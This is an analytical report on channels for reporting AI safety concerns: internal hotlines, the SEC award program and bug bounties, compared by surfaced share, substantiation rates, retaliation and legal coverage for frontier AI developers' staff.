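# Internal hotlines versus external bounties for reporting technical AI safety concerns

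## The two kinds of channel and how to compare them

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it through their work. An accountant who notices fake invoices, for example, can tell the employer or someone outside the company, such as a regulator. Most sizable companies run an internal reporting channel, and several US government programs pay for useful information from whistleblowers, sometimes millions of dollars. The choice between internal and external reporting now matters in practice for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their staff may see a danger long before anyone else can.

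### Hotlines, reward programs and bug bounties

An internal hotline is any channel that an employer provides for raising concerns inside the organisation. It can be a telephone line, a web form, an email address or a named officer, and an outside firm may run it. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting software, uses an equally broad definition, which counts open-door conversations and letters to leadership as reports. The definition affects the figures considerably. In 2025 the median organisation that logged reports from every route received 2.36 per 100 employees, against 1.06 for the median organisation that logged only telephone and web reports.

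The employer funds the hotline, decides who investigates, and usually pays the reporter nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from one developer's framework, under which employees raise possible breaches through a company policy and the company commits to investigating them and correcting any it substantiates. The company's speak-up culture scored 25% because the policy guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. A report may reach only a manager or a compliance officer. California's SB 53, an AI transparency law signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to tell their boards every quarter what was reported and how they responded, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research group LawAI.

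In an external reward program, a body outside the employer pays people for information about wrongdoing or danger. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) describes the best-known US examples. The securities and commodities regulators pay 10 to 30% of the sanctions when a tip leads to an enforcement action worth more than $1 million. The agency investigates, and the employer may not learn of the tip until the agency starts asking questions. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the federal government, also lets a private person file a qui tam suit on the government's behalf in return for a share of the money recovered.

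In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report a flaw in its product that the company can reproduce. A bounty offers money, as a reward program does, but the company funds it, receives the report first and checks the claim, as with a hotline. Because the flaw must be reproducible, the company can dismiss false reports fairly easily. This requirement also limits what people can report, since no outsider can reproduce a decision that managers made in a meeting.

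| | Internal hotline | External reward program | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the reporter | Usually nobody | A body outside the employer, often out of penalties | The company that makes the product |
| Who investigates | The employer, or a firm it hires | The outside body, and in a qui tam suit the reporter's lawyers too | The company |
| Who learns of it first | The employer | The outside body | The company |

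### Harm against the employer and harm by the employer

Whether an employer wants to receive a report depends largely on who is harmed. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, covers people who enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources. Employees had stolen or misused company assets in 90% of its cases. The company is the victim in those cases, so an honest director will want the report. NAVEX's largest category, workplace conduct, includes harassment and incivility between colleagues, which management can usually address without giving up any line of business.

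An internal report may not stop wrongdoing that the company itself gains from. Iwasaki (2025) describes how Pfizer illegally marketed its drug Bextra for uses that the US drug regulator had declined to approve on safety grounds. An employee reported this internally, but the company carried on. The employee then filed a qui tam suit, which led to federal and state investigations and a settlement.

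Buccirossi and his co-authors work out what may happen when top managers are the wrongdoers. Once an employee reports internally, the managers know that an external report may follow, and they can offer the employee a promotion or a bribe to keep quiet. The employee will accept anything above the expected gain from reporting outside plus the trouble of using the internal channel. The company will pay anything up to the fine it expects. If these sums were, to use invented figures, $310,000 and $2 million, any bribe in between would suit both sides, and the authorities would hear nothing. Buccirossi and his co-authors conclude that the law should not require people to report internally before they can claim an award.

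The conclusion is sound for companies of that sort, but the model leaves out the main argument for a hotline, because in the model an internal report never gets the problem fixed. Real employees seem to think it might. Iwasaki notes that in surveys most whistleblowers go to their employer first, even where they could collect a reward without doing so.

Most hotline statistics concern harm against the employer or between colleagues, whereas most worries about frontier AI concern danger that the employer creates, often by releasing a product it has strong reasons to release. A hotline's record with expense fraud is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with a dangerous model. The two kinds of harm are sometimes hard to tell apart, since an engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline may be deceiving management or doing what it wanted.

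### Three measures

The surfaced share is the fraction of known problems of a kind that first came to light through a given channel. Its weakness is that it excludes undiscovered problems. ACFE's examiners credit tips with exposing 43% of their cases, but ACFE acknowledges that its data do not cover all occupational fraud, which no survey of investigated cases could do.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud at large US companies goes undetected. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001, its clients, about a fifth of large listed companies, had to find new auditors, while journalists and short-sellers examined their books. The study counts only frauds that began before the scandal. If fraud had been equally common among the clients of other audit firms, which earlier research on audit quality supports,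 the extra cases found among Andersen's former clients show how much ordinary scrutiny misses. The chance of detection in normal times is then the rate of exposure among other firms' clients divided by the rate among Andersen's. The best estimate is one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24 to 45%. This is an upper bound, because some fraud must have escaped even the heavier scrutiny. The study counts alleged fraud, since companies settle such cases before a verdict, and the estimate ranges from 29 to 52% depending on which kind of misconduct is included.

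If only a third of problems are discovered, a channel that surfaced 40% of the known problems surfaced about 13% of all problems. This doesn't change which channel ranks higher when both draw on the same pool of problems, because the same correction applies to both. When the pools differ, it can reverse the ranking. A channel that surfaced 20% of the known problems in a field where 90% are discovered has surfaced 18% of the total, which is more than the first channel. The number of reports can't replace the unknown total either. Mitratech's *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026) points out that a low volume can mean a healthy workplace or one where people do not feel safe reporting.

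The second measure is false reports, those whose claim is untrue, whether the reporter was mistaken or lying. Organisations rarely count these directly. They instead publish a substantiation rate, the fraction of investigated reports that the investigator finds wholly or partly true. The median organisation in the NAVEX data had a rate of 44% in 2025, but the other 56% of reports were not necessarily false.

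Substantiation rates are hard to interpret because of how they are calculated and how their terms are defined. NAVEX excludes cases with insufficient information from the calculation. If investigators close 100 reports, substantiating 30, rejecting 40 and leaving 30 undecided for lack of evidence, the published rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%, even though only 30 of the 100 were substantiated. NAVEX uses "unsubstantiated" for a report that proves inaccurate as reported. The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency, which investigates fraud and corruption in the bank's projects, uses the same word when the evidence can neither prove nor disprove the allegation, and uses "unfounded" for an allegation with no basis in fact. Comparing substantiation rates therefore requires knowing which definition the investigators used. Investigators also sometimes substantiate false reports and reject true ones.

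The third measure is retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, harassment, blacklisting or loss of pay imposed because someone reported. Ideally, a study would follow up with everyone who had used a channel. Most figures cover only people who complained of retaliation, so they miss anyone who said nothing about a stalled career. Buccirossi and colleagues list delayed promotion and blacklisting within an industry as reprisals that protection laws often cannot address. A company's own count is also incomplete because employees who believe they have suffered retaliation are more likely to take that complaint outside the company, as Security Magazine reported of an earlier period.

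Complaints can also overstate retaliation, since a person may believe they were dismissed for reporting when there was another cause. Organisations in the NAVEX data substantiated only 16% of retaliation allegations, compared with 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property. This is probably partly because threats tend to have witnesses, while proving retaliation depends on establishing a manager's motive. NAVEX warns boards that few reports of retaliation do not necessarily mean a low risk of it.

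### How many of the reports are true

A channel that brings in more true reports may bring in more false ones as well, and somebody has to sort them, a step known as triage. Precision is the share of incoming reports that are true. Let b be the share of staff who know of a real problem, r1 the chance that such a person reports, and r0 the chance that a person without a real problem reports anyway. Then:

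**precision = b·r1 / (b·r1 + (1−b)·r0)**

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 staff, 20 of whom know of a real problem, so b is 0.02. With a hotline, r1 is 0.3 and r0 is 0.005. The 20 send in 6 true reports and the other 980 send in about 5 false ones, for a precision of 55%. If an outside body then offers a reward that raises r1 to 0.6 and r0 to 0.02, the true reports double to 12, the false ones rise to about 20, and precision drops to 38%. Of the 21 or so additional reports, 6 are true. Whether the additional reports are worth having depends on how much effort it takes to check a report and how much harm a missed problem would do. For a danger that could kill many people, the harm would far outweigh the effort.

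Precision also falls as real problems become rarer, even if people behave as before. With 2 informed employees instead of 20, precision is about 11% for the hotline and 6% for the reward.

The formula counts reports rather than distinct problems. If all 20 employees know of the same problem and decide independently, at least one will almost certainly report it to the hotline, since the chance that all 20 stay silent is below one in a thousand. If each knows of a different problem, 14 of the 20 stay hidden. A problem known only to a small team is therefore much less likely to surface than one known to a whole department. The value of b can also change. The McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which very large rewards lead companies to keep information from their staff, so that fewer people know enough to report.

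### The reporter's decision

Behind r1 and r0 are individual people weighing what they stand to gain and lose. In its simplest form, a person reports if moral motive plus expected award exceeds expected loss from retaliation:

**m + p·A > q·L**

Here m is the value in money that the person places on doing the right thing, p is the chance of receiving an award of size A, and q is the chance of retaliation that would cost them L. In an invented case with a 10% chance of a $1 million award and a 30% chance of losing $500,000, the expected award is $100,000 and the expected loss is $150,000, so the person reports only if m is more than $50,000. A hotline that pays nothing has to rely on m or on keeping q and L small. L can include equity as well as salary, as the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements with departing employees showed.

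An award also tempts people who have nothing true to report. Givati (2016), in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, builds a model around this risk and the personal cost to reporters. Buccirossi and colleagues add a penalty, f, for reporters convicted of fabricating a claim. They leave out moral motives and assume that a court is more likely than not to accept a true claim and to reject a false one. Without retaliation, an award equal to the penalty is then enough to attract honest reporters and deter dishonest ones. If every reporter also suffers a retaliation cost P, an award of f + 2P has the same effect. With a penalty of $100,000 and a retaliation cost of $200,000, that award is $500,000.

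In this model, the employee knows for certain whether the company is guilty. That is plausible for forged invoices but much less so for a disputed test result. A penalty for lying will not deter someone who is sincerely mistaken, because they expect to win, so a technical channel would need good triage more than harsh punishment.

### What counts as a technical frontier AI concern

A technical frontier AI concern is a claim about a model, its testing or its protection that bears on serious harm to the public and takes technical evidence to judge. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an example of a withheld dangerous-capability result. Internal tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon to users who get around its safeguards, and the company releases it anyway. California's general whistleblower statute would have protected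 an employee who reported this to the government only if the company had also broken a law. A report for which the law forbids retaliation is called a protected disclosure, and whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it.

As a second example, suppose a team at a large developer releases an updated model without testing whether it can carry out cyberattacks, because the test would have delayed the launch. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so skipping the test is unlawful if the developer committed to it in its framework. If the framework didn't include the test, skipping it may well be legal.

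Weak protection of model weights is even harder to classify. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief who copies them can run it without the developer's controls. An engineer might find that far too many accounts can download them. Section 1107 of the California Labor Code treats unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury, or property damage or loss. Before any theft, the engineer would have to argue that the lax security creates a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk of a single incident, of certain listed kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

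If regulators calculate an award as a percentage of a penalty, the award is zero when no law provides for a penalty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports, on the model of "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity. This would reduce what a reporter expects to lose by reporting, but the award would still be zero. The outside body would also have to understand the reports it received, and LawAI finds that the California agencies that take reports under SB 53 still need access to specialists who can evaluate those reports.

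## Company ethics hotlines

Most large employers run an ethics hotline, partly because the law pushes them to. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. In the European Union, a directive requires every organisation with 50 or more staff to set up an internal channel, as U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* explains. A hotline can also help reduce fines. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), a Harvard Business School working paper, notes that a US company's fine can fall by as much as 95% if it had an effective compliance system, including a hotline, at the time of the offence. Yet auditors do not normally check that the hotline works, and historically regulators have not either.

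### From intake to outcome

Suppose a clerk notices that a manager keeps approving payments to a supplier that delivers nothing. The clerk can report this anonymously through a web form and log in later to answer questions. In the NAVEX data for 2025, the median delay between an incident and a report was 8 days, or 15 days for accounting matters. At the median organisation, anonymous reporters returned to the system for only 31% of their reports, so investigators often couldn't get answers to follow-up questions.

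Somebody then has to decide who should investigate the report. *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, a guide from the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, reports that 41% of organisations administered their hotlines entirely in-house and 11% outsourced them entirely. One organisation described a working group from human resources, security, legal, compliance and internal audit that passes each case to the right department, reviews the result and goes through the statistics with the chief executive every quarter. Such a group is well placed to deal with the clerk's report but would struggle with a disputed safety test, because none of those departments normally employs people who could judge one.

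The median organisation in the NAVEX data took 28 days to close a case in 2025, up from 21 the year before, and bribery cases took 68. Depending on the subject, organisations closed between 15 and 25% of cases within a day of receiving them, but NAVEX warns that many of these have gone to another department, which is still investigating.

If the investigator substantiates the report, the outcome varies a good deal with the subject. The figures below show the share of substantiated reports that led to each outcome in 2025, excluding training, referrals and miscellaneous outcomes.

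| Subject of the report | No action | Policy change | Discipline | Departure of the person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft of company assets | 6.2% | 2.3% | 33.5% | 41.9% |
| Accounting and auditing | 10.9% | 7.3% | 25.8% | 28.8% |
| Workplace conduct | 10.5% | 5.5% | 42.6% | 19.5% |
| Business integrity | 16.9% | 8.6% | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Environment, health and safety | 22.4% | 12.1% | 20.0% | 13.5% |

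Business integrity covers how an organisation treats customers, patients, personal data and the law, which makes it the category closest to harm caused by the employer. These reports led to dismissals less than a quarter as often as reports of theft, and organisations were almost three times as likely to take no action. Part of the gap arises because some problems, such as a leaking pipe or a badly designed form, may have no culprit to dismiss. But the pattern is also what one would expect if companies act more firmly when their own money is taken.

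### Testing hotlines from outside

In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), the published version of the Harvard study, Soltes tested whether hotlines work by using them. Soltes made four inquiries at each of nearly 250 companies, about manipulated financial statements, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each inquiry described possible misconduct and asked the company how to respond. An outsider who only reports wrongdoing can't see whether the company acts on the report, but a request for guidance calls for an answer, which Soltes could read and time.

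One fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting. Soltes found twelve kinds, including disconnected telephone lines, email addresses that bounced messages and links to the wrong web page. About 10% of companies did not respond in good time. The two groups may overlap, so adding them together to get a 30% failure rate would be wrong. A company with a disconnected telephone line may also have a working web form, but a nervous employee who gets no answer may not try it.

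When asked about a possible bribe, companies with signs of weak internal controls tended to say, without asking for more information, that it was fine to go ahead. The working paper also found that 13% of companies discouraged anonymity, for example by urging callers to identify themselves. Those companies were more likely to have weak controls and recent regulatory violations, so anonymous reporting was discouraged more often where staff probably had more to report.

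Soltes found in the working paper that more than 90% of companies replied promptly, and concluded that critics who say companies routinely ignore allegations are overstating their case. That is fair for replies, but the test could not observe investigations, and two of Soltes's own examples show companies failing to act on reports they had received. The security company ADT received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year through its hotline, and before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. Staff later found at least seven calls, going back two years, about a single scheme that cost the company over $100,000. Acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000. Neglect is the likely explanation, since ADT was itself the victim of the scheme. At the bank Wells Fargo, officers took no steps after numerous hotline reports that employees were opening fraudulent customer accounts.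 Those accounts helped staff to meet sales targets, which gave managers a reason not to investigate.

### How much fraud employees' tips expose

The best-known figures on what tips achieve come from ACFE, whose 2026 study covers 2,402 cases of fraud in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audit 15%, and management review 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers and suppliers. Multiplying 43% by 55% gives employees' tips a surfaced share of about 24%.

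That 24% is a little uncertain because another 14% of the tips were anonymous. Examiners could choose more than one answer, so some of these tips may already be counted in the 55%. If employees sent all the anonymous tips and none were already counted in the 55%, the employees' share would rise to about 30% of cases. The result is at least stable over time, since ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also credited tips with 43% of cases and employees with 52% of the tips.

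ACFE observes that whistleblowers frequently report to a person instead of a hotline, most often their direct supervisor. Tips include these conversations, so formal hotlines account for a smaller share of detected fraud than employee tips as a whole, by an unknown amount. Among people who used a formal route, 46% used a web form, 34% email and 23% the telephone.

ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Both conditions probably raise the share of cases that began with a tip, because a tip often names a suspect. Of the examiners, 59% worked in-house for a single organisation, so they would hear more about frauds reported by colleagues than about those uncovered by journalists or regulators. All the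 cases involve people defrauding their own employer, so the 24% is weak evidence about frauds that companies commit against customers or the government.

Even within that group, owners and executives were harder to catch. Their frauds lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. Victim organisations dismissed 75% of the employees but only 52% of the owners and executives.

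ACFE also compares organisations with and without hotlines. The median loss was $100,000 with a hotline and $150,000 without one, and the median fraud lasted 12 months rather than 17. However, all 18 anti-fraud measures that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. The difference was bigger for codes of conduct, which cannot detect fraud, than for hotlines. Organisations with a code lost half as much as those without. Much of the hotline gap probably exists because carefully run organisations adopt all of these measures and would suffer less from fraud anyway. Size also complicates the comparison, because 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, against 24% of smaller ones.

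One of the 18 measures was paying whistleblowers, which only 14% of the organisations did. Their median loss was barely lower, at $100,000 against $108,000 for the rest, but they discovered fraud sooner, after 8 months instead of 12. The same doubt about cause applies here, but the result is interesting because employer rewards combine a hotline with money that usually comes only from outside.

ACFE claims that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, but this does not follow from its own numbers. Its evidence is that 71% of the employees who submitted such tips had been trained and 29% had not. However, 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so we would expect about 67% of these tips to come from trained staff even if training made no difference. On these figures, an organisation that trained its employees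 was only about 1.2 times as likely as one that did not to learn of its fraud from an employee.

### Hotline use and later lawsuits

It might be better to judge hotlines by whether companies that use them heavily get into less trouble afterwards. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two business school professors, tried this with NAVEX's records. Their data comprised nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies, according to Pelletier (2019), in *Whistleblower Hotlines*. They measured use by how many employees made reports, how much information the reports contained, and how often managers followed them up, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

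In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch summarize the main results of their 2018 draft. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use (a measure of how far companies typically differ from the average) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. For a company that would otherwise have paid $50 million in settlements over those three years, a 20.4% reduction would save about $10 million. U4 notes that the published 2020 article also links more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

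These are correlations, and bias could run in either direction. A company with more misconduct should receive more reports and face more lawsuits. That would make hotlines look harmful, so the negative link counts in their favour. But good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits by other means. This is plausible, since companies that used their hotlines actively tended to be older and more profitable, while those with weak corporate governance or signs of manipulated earnings used theirs less. Hotlines were not assigned to companies at random, and without random assignment or something similar, it is hard to know how much of the difference they caused.

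Stubben and Welch believe that greater hotline use is linked to fewer lawsuits because reports let managers deal with problems early. But a company that hears of a problem early can also pay the employee to keep quiet, as in the model by Buccirossi and his co-authors, and this too would reduce lawsuits. Either explanation should also mean fewer reports to regulators, yet Stubben and Welch found no link between hotline use and the number of those reports. Perhaps they were too rare for a difference to show.

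### How many reports hold up

Reports to hotlines are common and increasing. The 2026 NAVEX benchmark covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. The median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, up from 1.57 in each of the two previous years. Rates varied widely, from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees, even after excluding the top and bottom tenth of organisations.

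The figures come from organisations that buy NAVEX's hotlines and software, and no one else has a comparable collection. NAVEX includes only organisations with at least ten reports in the year, so the data may leave out hotlines that nobody trusts or knows about. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in the view that a rising number of reports is healthy. That view may well be right, and Stubben and Welch's results support it, but those results also rely on NAVEX data.

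The median substantiation rate is 44% overall, but 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Some anonymous reports are surely false, since a false accusation is less risky when nobody can trace it. But anonymous reports are also harder to prove, especially if the reporter never logs in again, and organisations may investigate them less thoroughly. The management magazine strategy+business describes an experiment in which company directors read a complaint about possible accounting fraud, either with a name attached or without. Those who read the anonymous version were less likely to investigate in depth, and they budgeted an average of about $24,000 for the investigation, against $40,000 for the named version. Investigators' lower effort therefore explains part of the difference in substantiation rates.

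Anonymous reports made up 55% of reports at the median organisation, which is too many to give up. Medians do not combine exactly, but as a rough estimate, 55 of every 100 decided reports would be anonymous. At the rates above, investigators would substantiate about 19 of the anonymous reports and 22 or 23 of the named ones. A company that refused anonymous reports would risk losing nearly half of its substantiated cases, unless some anonymous reporters were willing to give their names.

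Substantiation rates also varied by route, from 33% for telephone reports and 39% for web reports to 60% for other routes, mostly conversations, emails and letters. At the median organisation, only 3% of reports by these other routes were anonymous, against 71% of web reports, and a manager who passes on a concern may already have thrown out the weak ones. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are more truthful face to face.

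Substantiation rates vary even more between organisations, from 8 to 83% after excluding the top and bottom tenth. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, which does not sell hotlines, also found large differences between companies in substantiation rates and in how long investigations took. Employees at one company are unlikely to be ten times as accurate as those at another, so some of the variation must come from what investigators require as proof. A single company's rate is therefore poor evidence of how many of its reports are false.

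Hardly any hotline reports concern technical danger. Product quality and safety, probably the nearest category to a worry about an unsafe AI model, accounted for only 0.69% of reports in 2025, while workplace conduct made up almost half. Investigators substantiated 69% of the product reports, well above the overall rate. This is somewhat encouraging for technical channels, but investigators can't inspect a prediction about what a model might do when strangers use it the way they can inspect a cracked part or a contaminated batch.

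### What happened to the people who reported

The figures on retaliation differ so much that they are very unlikely to measure the same thing. According to Jaeger, 46% of respondents worldwide who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation in a 2023 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US research and membership body. The share was the same in 2020. The survey covered more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*, a university newsletter.

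Company records show far less retaliation than the survey. Retaliation complaints made up 1.2% of all reports in the NAVEX data for 2025, or about 12 in every 1,000. At the 16% substantiation rate given in section one, at most 2 of those were upheld. If 46% of reporters suffer retaliation, there should be nearer 460 cases per 1,000 reports. Even if nine in ten of the survey respondents who said they had suffered retaliation were mistaken, 46 cases would remain.

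The comparison is rough because ECI asked about any report of misconduct, including telling a boss in person, and managers can more easily punish someone whose name they know than someone who files an anonymous web form. Some of the missing complaints probably went to lawyers or regulators. But the gap is so large that most people who feel punished probably never tell the hotline. They have little reason to, since it belongs to the employer they believe is punishing them.

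A survey has the great advantage of reaching these people, but like a complaint, it records only what they believe about the cause. Measuring how much retaliation there is requires knowing how often the same things happen to people who saw misconduct and stayed silent. If, purely for illustration, 46% of those who reported and 30% of those who stayed silent had been passed over, excluded or harassed, reporting would account for about 16 of the 46 percentage points, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. A survey of people in work can also understate retaliation, because it can easily miss those who lost their jobs for reporting and have not found another.

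Results from these surveys also change more than workplaces plausibly do. In the United States, ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the retaliation rate at 44%, compared with 22% in 2013. Actual retaliation is unlikely to have doubled in about five years, particularly as the share of employees who reported the misconduct they saw had risen to a record 69%. A change in the questions or the sample may explain some of the increase. Results also depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In ECI's *The State of Speak-Up Culture* (2023), more than half of employees agreed that they could speak up without fear of retaliation, but according to the VCU newsletter, only 8% worked in what ECI classed as a speak-up culture.

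So the 46% is best read as the share of reporters who believe they suffered for reporting. That belief matters almost as much as the truth to the next employee deciding whether to report, because colleagues hear the story and adjust their own estimate of the risk. Many employers don't seem to check what their employees believe. ASIC found that 58% of companies had not asked employees about the whistleblower program or the speak-up culture in the past year, and that 14% had given nobody the job of protecting whistleblowers from harm.

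## The US securities regulator's award program

Employees who doubt that their company's hotline will act can report wrongdoing that harms US investors to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which offers awards for such reports. Congress created the award program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial reform law passed after the 2008 banking crisis. By the SEC's count, it had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people by September 2023. Awards in the three years since then bring the total to about $2.4 billion. Some bills covering AI insiders copy the program's payment formula.

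### What the SEC pays for

The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. Information is original if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it. A submission is voluntary if the person makes it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. The person must also submit the information to the SEC, so telling only a journalist does not count.

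The information has to concern a violation of securities law. An employee might qualify for an award by reporting that an AI developer falsely told investors it had tested a model for dangerous capabilities. The employee would probably not qualify if the developer had skipped the tests without misleading investors, even if the model was very dangerous.

A tipster can stay anonymous by submitting the tip through a lawyer, but must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays an award. SEC staff can send follow-up questions to the lawyer, whereas most people who report through anonymous hotlines never log in again to answer them. Lawyers who work for a share of the award also have a reason to turn away weak cases.

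Once an action produces sanctions above the threshold, the SEC posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award. Successful claimants share 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects, which is often much less than the sum it orders. If it orders $20 million and collects $12 million, the award is between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses. The SEC granted this person an award but paid nothing, because it had collected nothing by the time of the final order.

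The SEC does not require people to report internally first, but it may raise the award percentage for those who do. If an employee reports to their employer and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as having arrived on the day of the internal report, so the employee keeps their place ahead of anyone who reports later.

The bonus for reporting internally matters mainly in large cases. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a claimant should receive the full 30% of the money collected if that is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against them, such as taking part in the misconduct. The presumption therefore covers collections of up to about $16.7 million. A helpful claimant in a case that brings in $10 million can expect $3 million with or without an internal report. The bonus could be large in a $100 million case, where each extra percentage point is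 worth $1 million.

In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had unreasonably delayed reporting, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It reduced none because the whistleblower had interfered with an employer's internal reporting system.

### Tips and awards in fiscal 2025

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and two people submitted about 12,000 of them. Whistleblower tips made up roughly half of the record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that the law firm Orrick (2026) reports for that year.

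The same two people had sent about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024, according to another law firm's note, Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* Without their tips, the total was flat over those two years and then rose by more than a third. The table combines these counts with award totals that Wang (2026) compiled in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* for an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers.

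| Fiscal year | Tips from the two people | All other tips | Awards | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million |

Dividing the 48 awards of fiscal 2025 by the 15,000 other tips gives about 0.3%. Tips that did not lead to an award were not necessarily false.

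One reason is delay. The SEC has to investigate, win or settle the case, invite claims and decide them, so the people who won awards in 2025 mostly sent their tips years earlier, when the SEC received fewer. If all 48 had sent their tips in fiscal 2018, when the SEC received about 5,300, their share would have been 0.9%. Payment can take even longer. The SEC paid $170 million in fiscal 2025 but granted just over $60 million in awards that year, so most of the money must have gone to people whose awards were granted in earlier years.

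The rules also exclude many true tips from awards. A tip that exposes a real fraud earns nothing if the sanctions total $600,000, or if the SEC already knew about the fraud from someone else. The agency can also pursue only a small fraction of the tips it receives. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026. Even if each action had started with a different tip, and 15,000 people had again sent tips, only 2.3% of the tips would have led to an action.

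Decisions on award claims don't measure whether tips are accurate either. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, which means about 15% of the claimants it decided on were successful. But the claimants applied after a successful case, and the SEC usually denies claims on grounds that concern the claimant's contribution. An accurate tip can be denied an award because, for example, staff never saw it, didn't use it, or received it after they had asked for the information.

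The SEC also barred five people from the program that year for frivolous award claims. It can bar anyone who makes three or more claims with no plausible connection to the cases concerned. Making a baseless claim for an award is different from accusing an innocent company, and the annual report contains no count of false tips.

The two prolific tipsters sent 44% of the total and accounted for all of the growth between fiscal 2023 and 2024, which shows how easy it is to send a tip. Staff can presumably set aside many of these tips quickly once they recognise the senders. Several thousand plausible but weak tips from different people would be much harder to sort.

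Many of the tips probably come from outsiders. Tipsters classified 28% of their reports as market manipulation and 27% as offering fraud, in which someone sells investments on false pretences. Victims and other traders can notice both. Only 11% concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, where an employee's inside knowledge would help most. The SEC's totals are therefore a poor guide to how many tips a program for AI company staff would attract.

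The share of SEC cases that began with a tip is hard to work out, but the number of cases behind the awards gives a rough estimate. The fiscal 2025 awards related to 31 enforcement actions. In fiscal 2021 to 2024 the SEC brought roughly 430 to 500 standalone actions a year, excluding follow-on proceedings against people already convicted or sanctioned. On those numbers, award-winning whistleblowers contributed to about 7% of cases. The true share could be lower, since some winners only helped with an investigation that was already open. It could also be higher, because the awards don't cover smaller cases or tipsters who never claimed. The 7% estimate is not comparable with ACFE's 24% for employees' tips, which concerns fraud against employers.

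### How much the SEC pays, and to whom

In fiscal 2026 the SEC made 65 awards totalling more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). That is 35% more awards than the year before and more than two and a half times as much money. The commodities regulator, a smaller agency with a similar program, awarded over $193 million in the same period, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen (2026).

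Figures from partway through the year gave a misleading picture of the program. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August, Wang could count only 27 awards, worth about $88 million excluding two whose amounts were undisclosed. More than half of the year's awards must have come in its last seven weeks.

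A few people receive most of the money. In Wang's count, three awards of $50 million, $20 million and $7 million made up nearly 90% of the total, while 14 people received less than $500,000 each. The same was true in better years such as fiscal 2023, when a single award of $279 million made up almost half of the total. Without it, that year's average would have been $4.8 million rather than $8.8 million.

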